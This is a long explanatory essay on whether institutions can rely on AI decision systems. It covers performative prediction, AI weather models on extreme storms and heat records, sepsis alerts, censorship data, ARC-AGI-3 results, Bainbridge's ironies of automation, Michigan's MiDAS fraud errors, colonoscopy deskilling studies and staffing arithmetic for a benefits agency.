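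Imagine that 2% of claimants with irregular incomes would commit fraud if the agency treated them like everyone else. The more fraud the model predicts, the longer the agency delays their payments, so more of them commit fraud by taking undeclared cash jobs to pay the rent. Suppose the actual fraud rate is 2% plus half the predicted rate. If the model predicts 2%, the actual rate becomes 3%. Engineers retrain the model to predict 3%, and the actual rate becomes 3.5%. With further retraining, both rates settle at about 4%.

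Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the population it has produced no longer changes it. The model passes its tests, but it causes half the fraud it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. The software in the feedback loop described earlier learned from its own answers, whereas every label here is correct but describes people the model has changed.

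Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the population reacts weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues state the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the population moves when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β is how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training adjusts the settings. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, an agency might send its inspectors to whichever of two districts had more fraud last year, and the fraudsters might respond by moving to the other. Each new model would then match last year's data but send inspectors to the district the fraudsters had just left.

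Stability doesn't guarantee a good result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an institution can lower its error by learning about people or by steering them into behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, if delays discourage people with irregular incomes from applying for help they need, the agency's error rate falls because the remaining claims are easier to judge.

These results are theorems, supported by a simulation of credit scoring in which applicants could alter details such as their number of credit lines. The theorems and simulation don't establish how strongly real claimants react. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same population, but fraudsters remember what worked last time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews later methods, including retraining in smaller steps so that the model and the population don't keep overshooting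 in response to each other.

### Do the same limits apply to large general-purpose models?

Some institutions rent a general-purpose model instead of training one on their own records. Expected loss is defined the same way for these models, and a case can still be ambiguous no matter how much data the model was trained on. Plaut cites research finding that, in a wide range of settings, language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from the training data.

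The error bounds are harder to apply. Most developers don't publish their training data, so a customer can't measure the distance between P and its own claims. The models are also so flexible that the sampling term s would be enormous. Chen and Xia avoid this term, but their bound requires a limit on how sharply a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. They acknowledge that this limit is hard to work out for transformers, the design behind most large language models. They therefore treat the model's internal representation of a case as the input and analyse only the simple final step. This makes the calculation possible, but it still requires correct answers for cases from the new population.

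It is more debatable how much remains unfamiliar to a model trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model has probably processed many accounts of recessions, and might connect a waiter's irregular deposits with a wave of restaurant closures. An agency can also put a new law into the model's instructions, which may fix that kind of concept shift without retraining. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* provides some evidence that broad training helps. It tested 7,650 shifts between places, using three sets of real records, and found that representations from language models helped other models adapt. But no text written before the recession contains this month's fraud rate among people with irregular incomes, so broad training probably helps more with unusual inputs than with changes in what those inputs mean.

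Plaut thinks distribution shift is inevitable for AI that acts in the real world, because the world will eventually produce situations that were impossible at the time of training. He also recognizes other causes of failure: testers sometimes miss faults that were already present in training, and several systems that are safe separately can do harm together.

Theorists are still working out how performative prediction applies to these models. The original guarantee that retraining stabilizes requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks generally lack. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that later work has obtained stability for neural networks too. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the analysis to language models and connects it with *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lose some of the variety in the original data.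 If developers train future models on case notes that earlier models wrote, a rare kind of claim could disappear from the training data even though people still make such claims.

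## How large have these failures been, and are they shrinking?

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of how AI copes with unfamiliar situations, because forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right and can compare AI with a method that works quite differently. A *physics-based model* uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. An AI weather model learns from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. It runs at least ten thousand times faster, and the best AI models are now more accurate on average.

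### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used worldwide weather records from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, a model that needs little enough computing to retrain many times. They trained one version on records that excluded every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Low pressure goes with strong winds, so this removed roughly every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-point scale. It also reduced the data by a quarter. To check that the smaller training set alone wouldn't cause failures, they trained another version on records that had lost a random quarter but kept all the strong storms.

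Each version then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained with strong storms did fairly well, although they tended to underestimate how strong the storms would get. The version trained without them typically forecast pressures no lower than about 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm in these records falls below 970. If a storm was already stronger than any in the training data when the forecast began, this version predicted that it would weaken. In 2023 Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in one day. The forecast was for a Category 3 storm, and the output included no sign that it might be wrong.

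Yet the same version forecast the paths of storms, the strength of weaker storms and ordinary global weather about as well as the other versions. An agency that tested it only on typical weather would have seen no difference.

The researchers also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time. A version trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that Pacific storms would intensify, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. On 3 of 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on everything. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help in this way. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds and pressure are related differently.

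The experiment tested one kind of weather on one model, FourCastNet, which was no longer among the newest in 2025. Training it once took about a week on four powerful processors, so repeating the test on larger models would require a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way.

### Record-breaking weather

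Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, left the training data alone and looked for real weather outside its range. For each place and calendar month, they found the most extreme temperatures and winds between 1979 and 2017, the years covered by the AI models' training data. They then collected every reading from 2020 that went beyond these records. There were 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. (These are not separate events, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring places.)

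Over the whole year, most of the AI models beat HRES, a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But HRES was more accurate than all of them on record-breaking readings at almost every forecast length. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each place had a soft limit that the forecasts hardly went beyond. Results for 2018 were similar.

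*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of this kind are unfair to AI. Suppose the local record is 38 degrees, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 40 and a 70% chance of reaching only 34. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and training pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes, here 35.8 degrees. The AI therefore appears to rule out a new record, even though there is a 30% chance of one. HRES simulates one possible day, so it will sometimes forecast 40. On days when the record does fall, HRES will look better even if its forecasts contain no more information about the weather.

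Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They repeated their comparison on the occasions when a forecast, rather than the weather itself, exceeded the record, and HRES again performed better. But the two kinds of model were still forecasting different things.

Wessel and colleagues therefore tested two newer AI *ensembles* on heat over land in 2022. Each ensemble is a set of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible weather. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at estimating the probability that a heat record would be broken. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

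Some of that lead depends on what counts as a record. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking readings, but only 317,268 appear in both. WeatherNext 2 had a clear advantage on the reconstruction it was trained on. On the other, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble sometimes did better. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles were ahead again, by 7% to 19%. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

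The physics-based ensemble also improved greatly after a simple statistical correction that weather services commonly apply. It then missed about as few records as the AI, but its probabilities were still less accurate. Wessel and colleagues studied only heat in a single year, and say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles too.

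This criticism seriously weakens the case that AI models are worse than physics-based models at forecasting extremes. It weakens the evidence from the missing-storm experiment much less, because every version of FourCastNet produced the same kind of forecast and differed only in its training data. The two findings are also compatible, because weather that sets a local record may still be common in the training data. Forty degrees was a record in London in July 2022, but the data contain many such days from hotter places.

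### Learning from other places

In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The flooding killed five people and cost insurers about $3 billion. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined three AI models whose training data for that area included no more than 33 millimetres over the same period of time. Two of them had forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third got the timing right but forecast less than 33.

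The researchers distinguish two ways AI models could have learned to forecast the Dubai storm. *Extrapolation* would mean learning from weaker storms around Dubai that heavier ones were possible. *Translocation* would mean learning from similar storms elsewhere with equally heavy rain, many of which were in the training data. They found signs of translocation and none of extrapolation. The evidence is less direct than in the FourCastNet study, because they adjusted models that were already trained instead of training new ones without the similar storms. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the case doesn't show that AI models forecast better than physics-based ones.

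Translocation helps systems that can learn from the whole world, but it may help a benefits agency less. Air and water obey the same laws in Dubai and Texas, while rules on savings, part-time work and who counts as a household can differ between countries. An agency usually trains its software on its own country's claims, so its data may not include a kind of recession that has already happened elsewhere.

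### Newer cyclone forecasts

AI forecasts of tropical cyclones are improving quickly but unevenly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) evaluated the AI model Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For storms in 2025, the best of them beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases at placing forecasts near the storm's true position. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble was more accurate on these. An average score over the whole region around a storm can hide such an error. The paper also compared two AI models on earlier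 storms, and the one with the better regional score was worse on peak winds for most of the first week.

Google DeepMind addressed the wind problem by adding data on rare events. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on ordinary weather records and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The ordinary records are too coarse to capture a storm's peak winds. The cyclone database was far smaller, about 10 megabytes compared with 20 million, but it included measurements of the peak winds that earlier models got wrong.

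The new model's three-day forecasts of wind speed had an error 3.75 knots smaller than those of a specialised American physics-based model, a gain that had previously taken about ten years. Its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Storms that strengthen very fast are the hardest to forecast. One score for these forecasts divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. The new model raised this score from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which still means one miss or false alarm for every correct warning.

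Most of this evidence comes from the developer, though staff from the US National Hurricane Center and Britain's Met Office were co-authors. The evidence fits well with the FourCastNet experiment. The model forecast strong storms better when it had more information about them, but this doesn't establish that it could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

### What forecasters run beside AI

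ECMWF has kept its physics-based system and began running an AI model beside it in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). That July, it added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts. ECMWF says it aims to combine the strengths of both approaches, not to replace the older one (*Newsletter No 187*, 2026). The US National Hurricane Center has also started using WeatherNext Cyclones as one of several sources for its official forecasts.

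These agencies have good reasons beyond caution. When Alet and colleagues combined their model with the Hurricane Center's existing average of other models, wind-speed errors fell by another 6%. For forecasts several days ahead, the existing average was better than the AI model alone. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events, although the later results on heat make that harder to defend for all kinds of weather.

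By the definition used here, ECMWF doesn't depend on AI for its forecasts, since its physics-based system would keep running if the AI failed. It is less certain that the AI could run without the physics-based system, because ECMWF's technical notes say the latest AI ensemble takes its starting conditions from that system. If the centre closed the physics-based system to save money, it would lose its fallback and have to find another source of starting conditions for the AI.

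### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Hospitals rarely have a second method as good as the physics-based weather models. Many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2020 COVID-19 filled wards with patients who had fever and fast breathing, which can also be signs of sepsis. Hospitals also postponed many routine operations, so their mix of other patients changed too.

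The episode is an early example of distribution shift reaching many institutions within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the volume of alerts before and during the pandemic. Alert counts help measure the burden on nurses and doctors, but they are weak evidence about accuracy, because an increase could mean more false alarms or more patients in danger. To separate the two, researchers have to find out which patients later developed sepsis.

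*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer version of a widely used model from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. The AUROC, the ranking score explained earlier, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across institutions. Yet staff received a great many alerts, and only a small share of those alerts were correct.

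A model that ranks patients well can still easily produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software flags 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else. A model with an AUROC of 0.88 could perform roughly this well. It would produce 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only 17% of the alerts would be right.

None of this shows whether sepsis software would perform better in another pandemic. The newer study compared accuracy across hospitals, not before and after a sudden change. Accuracy varied between hospitals, so a hospital can't assume it will get the accuracy measured somewhere else.

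### What repression hides from AI

In weather and medicine, cases are usually missing from the data because they are rare, but they can also be missing because people are afraid. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and says that people under a repressive government adjust what they write and do, which leaves less useful information in the data used to train AI.

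Yang used an AI experiment and a data set on censorship in China to test how accurately AI censors. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell most during crises, when people reveal what they really want.

This could happen because censorship software learns from examples of posts that the authorities would want to remove, and there are few examples if people are too frightened to write them. When a crisis makes people angry enough to speak, they do so in ways that were rare or absent when the software was trained. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people keep inventing puns, euphemisms and sound-alike words to get past the software.

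Failed censorship may not be good for citizens, because the same lack of data would affect a government that used AI to learn what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that authoritarian rulers have two conflicting aims. They want to stop opponents from organising, which leads them to censor, and they want to know how angry people are, which censorship makes harder.

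In a hypothetical city of a million people, 40% oppose a lockdown. Only 1% of the opponents dare to say so online, while 10% of the supporters praise the lockdown, which makes 4,000 critical posts and 60,000 favourable ones. Software that classified every post correctly would label about 6% of them critical, and officials might conclude that hardly anyone objected. Then someone dies because of the lockdown, and a quarter of the opponents start posting. Critical posts jump to 100,000, although the number of opponents hasn't changed.

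The government would have been badly wrong before the crisis even though its software made no mistakes. Collecting ten times as many posts would have given the same 6%. During the crisis, when officials most need to know what people want, the software would also start misreading posts.

Yang measured the accuracy of censorship, so applying his result to the measurement of public opinion is an inference. The inference is reasonable because both tasks use data from people who have reasons to hide their views. Yang also writes in his abstract that more data doesn't easily solve the problem, but that the existence of freer countries can help censors. Posts from platforms such as X and Facebook contain the kinds of criticism that domestic data lack. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this helps only up to a point.

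Changing the software's settings doesn't restore the missing information either. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that if the threshold for calling something a threat is lowered, more harmless people are punished, and if it is raised, more real threats are missed.

A government can still ask people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that China also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police. Even with their help, the protests against lockdowns in 2022 grew over months. Local officials may hide bad news from their superiors, but they can hear complaints that nobody would put in writing. A government that replaced them with software would lose that source.

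A milder form of the problem could affect a benefits agency in a democracy. If claimants think complaining will get them investigated for fraud, they may stop complaining about wrong decisions. The agency would then receive fewer complaints and might believe its software had improved.

### General-purpose models and ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent progress on unfamiliar tasks comes from general-purpose models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. People can solve all of these environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

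*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another on 3 September. The set-ups used different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it receives at each step. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that doesn't favour any company, and the foundation uses it to compare models. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a long task.

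The standard harness is the better measure of how much models improved between March and September, but an institution deciding whether to buy a system may care more about the best result it could get with all the surrounding software. The gap of 37 percentage points suggests that this software can matter as much as a new model. The software also has to keep working, so it is part of the upkeep described earlier.

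AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, which makes it hard to argue that AI can't handle new situations. But the test is only partly like the work of a benefits office. In the test's interactive environments, the AI can try something, see what happens and try again. A benefits agency can't work out what a new law means by wrongly refusing a few thousand families, and it may not learn that a refusal was wrong until an appeal many months later. The environments also have a correct solution, whereas officials may still disagree about how to apply the law.

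A better test for the agency would use a law that took effect after the model's training data ended. Engineers could give the model the text of the law and have it decide several thousand real claims, without the agency acting on its answers. Experienced caseworkers would decide the same claims separately. Reviewers who didn't know which answers came from the model could then examine the disagreements. The test should run for several months, because the most unusual cases may not arrive in the first week.

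### Do people cope any better?

People and conventional models also fail in new situations. Wisconsin's benefits staff fell months behind in 2020, and even the physics-based ensemble missed about 40% of the heat records in one comparison. Judging an AI system's failure in a crisis therefore also requires evidence of how the alternatives would have performed.

A fair comparison of AI and human decisions has to use the same cases for both, chosen before anyone knows the results. Otherwise the worse method can easily look better. A forecaster who predicts a disaster every day will have a perfect record on days when disasters happen. Similarly, a collection of famous AI failures leaves out the crises that AI handled well and the human failures that attracted no attention.

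The caseworkers and the software should also answer the same question. If caseworkers can say "I'm not sure" but the software must say yes or no, the comparison tests the form of the answer as well as the judgement behind it. It would be better for both to give a probability of fraud, and to check how well calibrated each was. The caseworkers also need enough recent practice to represent a trained workforce.

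It is less obvious whether caseworkers and software should have the same information when they are compared. A test of judgement would give both the same files. But the main reason for keeping caseworkers may be that they can phone a claimant, so a test of whole institutions should allow those calls and count the time they take.

Time can change the result. Suppose the benefits agency gets 300,000 claims in one month of a recession, 40% of them from people with irregular incomes. As in the earlier example, the software gets 2% of ordinary claims and 30% of irregular ones wrong. Suppose also that the agency still has all 1,000 caseworkers, who together can decide 100,000 claims a month and get 5% of them wrong.

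| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Claims left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 39,600 | 0 |
| Caseworkers decide everything | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Software decides ordinary claims, caseworkers decide irregular ones | 8,600 | 20,000 |

Caseworkers are much more accurate overall in this example, but leaving 200,000 people without a decision could do more harm than the software's mistakes. Sharing the work between caseworkers and software is far better than using the software alone, provided the agency can tell which claims are irregular. It can here because the form records incomes. If nobody has thought to look for a certain type of claim, the software would probably decide those claims along with the ordinary ones.

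A fair comparison would also count a false accusation of fraud as worse than a payment delayed by two days.

The agency's current staff couldn't produce the result in the last row. Its 50 remaining caseworkers can decide 5,000 claims a month, but 120,000 need their attention. If the software decided the other 115,000, it would get about 34,500 of them wrong, leaving the agency in almost the same position as before.

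## Can people take over when the system fails?

In a recession, the benefits agency would do best to give unusual claims to caseworkers, but only if it still has enough who can do the job. The argument's fourth premise is that people can no longer take over. They might fail to notice that the system is wrong, they might have lost the skill to do its work, or there might be too few of them. An institution can have any of these problems without the others.

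### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot automate. Designers also expect operators to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

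An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle the controls like a beginner. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual, and he may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

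Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge points out that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would never acquire. The benefits agency's 50 remaining caseworkers learned the job when people decided every claim. Someone who joins today sees only the 5% of claims that the software doesn't decide, and misses the thousands of ordinary claims from which older colleagues learned what is normal.

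Bainbridge pointed out that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and that a person who has to step in suddenly can't do that. This matters less in an office, because a housing claim doesn't change while a caseworker reads it. The problem is much worse in a power grid. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

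The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper is a short argument with few numbers, so it doesn't show how fast skills fade or how often a takeover fails.

### Noticing the error

Bainbridge doubted that people could even watch an automatic system properly. Experiments on attention had found that nobody, however motivated, can keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control.

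Checking is harder still when an institution buys the system because human judgement wasn't good enough, then asks a human to judge whether the system's decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which seems too strong for benefit claims. A caseworker who is less accurate than the software on average may still notice that it refused a family for lacking a document that is in the file.

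*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In their review of research on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley link over-reliance to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They list workload and the machine's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. In one flight experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine obeyed it, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Lost skill doesn't explain the error, because the pilots knew a better response.

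Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in 2013 and failed to correct it for almost two years. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and the state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. If that rate held for all the cases, about 50,000 accusations were false.

The Detroit Free Press reported, in an article carried by Government Technology, that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed because of a major fault in importing data. Agency records indicate that officials should have known about the fault more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the system work without human intervention.

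The agency let the software accuse people without a caseworker's review, which would have been enough on its own to let the errors through. A caseworker who examined 20 accusations chosen at random would have found about 19 wrong, if the 93% error rate is typical. Critics often add that the agency had cut a large part of its staff before the errors came to light, which would have made checking harder.

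MiDAS appears to have relied largely on human-written rules, so it may not count as an AI decision system as defined here. Its main fault was missing data, not distribution shift. Still, it is good evidence that an institution can overlook a very high error rate when nobody is assigned to check for errors. It is not evidence of deskilling, because a person with the full file could have seen that many of the accusations were baseless.

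### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that using AI can erode people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

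*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI's help. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

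The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational. Once AI was available, the trial's dates determined who got it, but the relevant comparison here is between one season and the next.

The centres also became busier between those seasons. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the drop.

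The study's figures contain another hint that AI exposure wasn't the whole cause. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it, although chance could explain that difference. If fading skill were the only change, we would expect the software to make up more of the loss.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. For an institution that needs people to take over, this would be a much smaller problem than lost skill, since people might recover their concentration within days, whereas a lost skill could take months to rebuild. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show which explanation is right.

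A newer trial from Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages below aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

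| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. When it was taken away, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they had used it, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the software.

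The Norwegian trial is better suited to the question because it was planned in advance and measured each doctor after the AI was removed, but it isn't conclusive either. The experienced doctors' result is compatible with any rate between about 23%, which would be a fall, and about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI, so some other change over the three and a half years could have hidden a small loss.

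Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Neither colonoscopy study followed doctors who had used AI since their first examination. Such doctors are the medical equivalent of Bainbridge's later generations, and the most likely to be unable to take over.

### Finding enough staff

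Suppose the benefits agency notices its system's errors on the first day, and all 50 caseworkers are as good as ever. It will still have 570,000 claims waiting after six months of hiring and training. How long the backlog takes to clear depends on how far the new staff's capacity exceeds the number of new claims:

months to clear = backlog / (claims decided each month − claims received each month)

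| Caseworkers after six months | Claims decided each month | Months to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | Never |
| 1,100 | 110,000 | 57 |
| 1,200 | 120,000 | 28.5 |
| 1,500 | 150,000 | 11.4 |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 5.7 |

With 1,200 caseworkers, 20% more than it had before the software, the agency would clear its backlog almost three years after the failure. If caseworkers took the oldest claims first, a person who applied on the day the new staff started would wait nearly five months. It would take about another 22 months for waits to fall to one month, the longest claimants can bear.

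These figures assume that nobody has to teach the recruits, but each of the 50 caseworkers would have 23 people to train. If training takes up half their time, they decide only 2,500 claims a month and the backlog reaches 585,000. If the recruits then manage only 80 claims a month each for their first six months, the agency falls slightly further behind and clears the backlog about three and a half years after the failure. With faster training, so that half the recruits are ready after three months, the backlog peaks at about 400,000 and the full staff can clear it in 20 months.

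Michigan's experience in 2020 suggests that rapid hiring is possible. The state reported that new unemployment claims rose from 5,000 a week before the pandemic to a peak of more than 388,000. Its unemployment agency started with about 650 staff and more than quadrupled the number dealing with customers. But the invented agency would have to grow 24-fold, with far fewer experienced people to train the new staff. Some of Michigan's new staff may also have answered phones instead of deciding claims.

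Moving quickly caused problems there too. State auditors found that the agency hadn't made sure all new employees finished their training and was slow to cancel some departing employees' computer access, according to Michigan Public (2022). The agency's director blamed some of the failings on continuous hiring while staff were also setting up complicated new federal programmes.

Staff shortage is the best established of the three obstacles because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how people react to AI. It is also the easiest to measure in advance. An agency can count its caseworkers and the claims each one decides, but it would have to test them to know how much skill they have lost.

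### The enrichment paradox

Some researchers think lost skill could become almost impossible to recover. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI leads people to delegate more, delegation erodes their ability, and lower ability makes them delegate even more. The model uses human capability (H), from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, the AI's capability (K) on the same scale, and the share of work that people delegate (D).

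dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D²

The first equation gives how fast people's capability changes. Its first term is learning, which happens only on work that people still do themselves, and its second is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. The learning rate is α and the forgetting rate is β. People also learn faster when they already have some capability, and because of the small number ε, they can relearn even after losing all of it.

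In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people, at a rate set by γ. It also grows because people copy one another, which δ measures.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who followed these rules with some randomness. With K below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In the simulation, a small improvement in AI near the threshold of 0.85 causes a large loss of human ability.

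The exact threshold may depend partly on the starting conditions, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, which gives them a reason to delegate to any better AI. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the threshold stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, not an observed fact.

They go further in claiming that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equations don't support this. If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and the time needed to climb from no capability to a level H is

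t = ln( (H + ε) / (ε(1 − H)) ) / (α(1 + ε))

With the paper's standard values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, recovering from zero to half of full capability takes about 92 time units. The paper gives about 2,000 for the same recovery. That number equals 1/(αε), which applies the very slow initial rate of relearning to the whole recovery, whereas in the model people learn faster as they improve. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 78 units, which matches the model if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

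The standard version doesn't fix the length of a unit, so 92 units could be less than two years if a unit is a week, under eight years if it is a month, or 92 years if it is a year. But a longer unit also means less forgetting per year. At the paper's standard forgetting rate of 0.03, a fully capable society that delegated everything for ten years and then switched the AI off would need at most about 23 years to return to 90% of full capability, whatever the unit.

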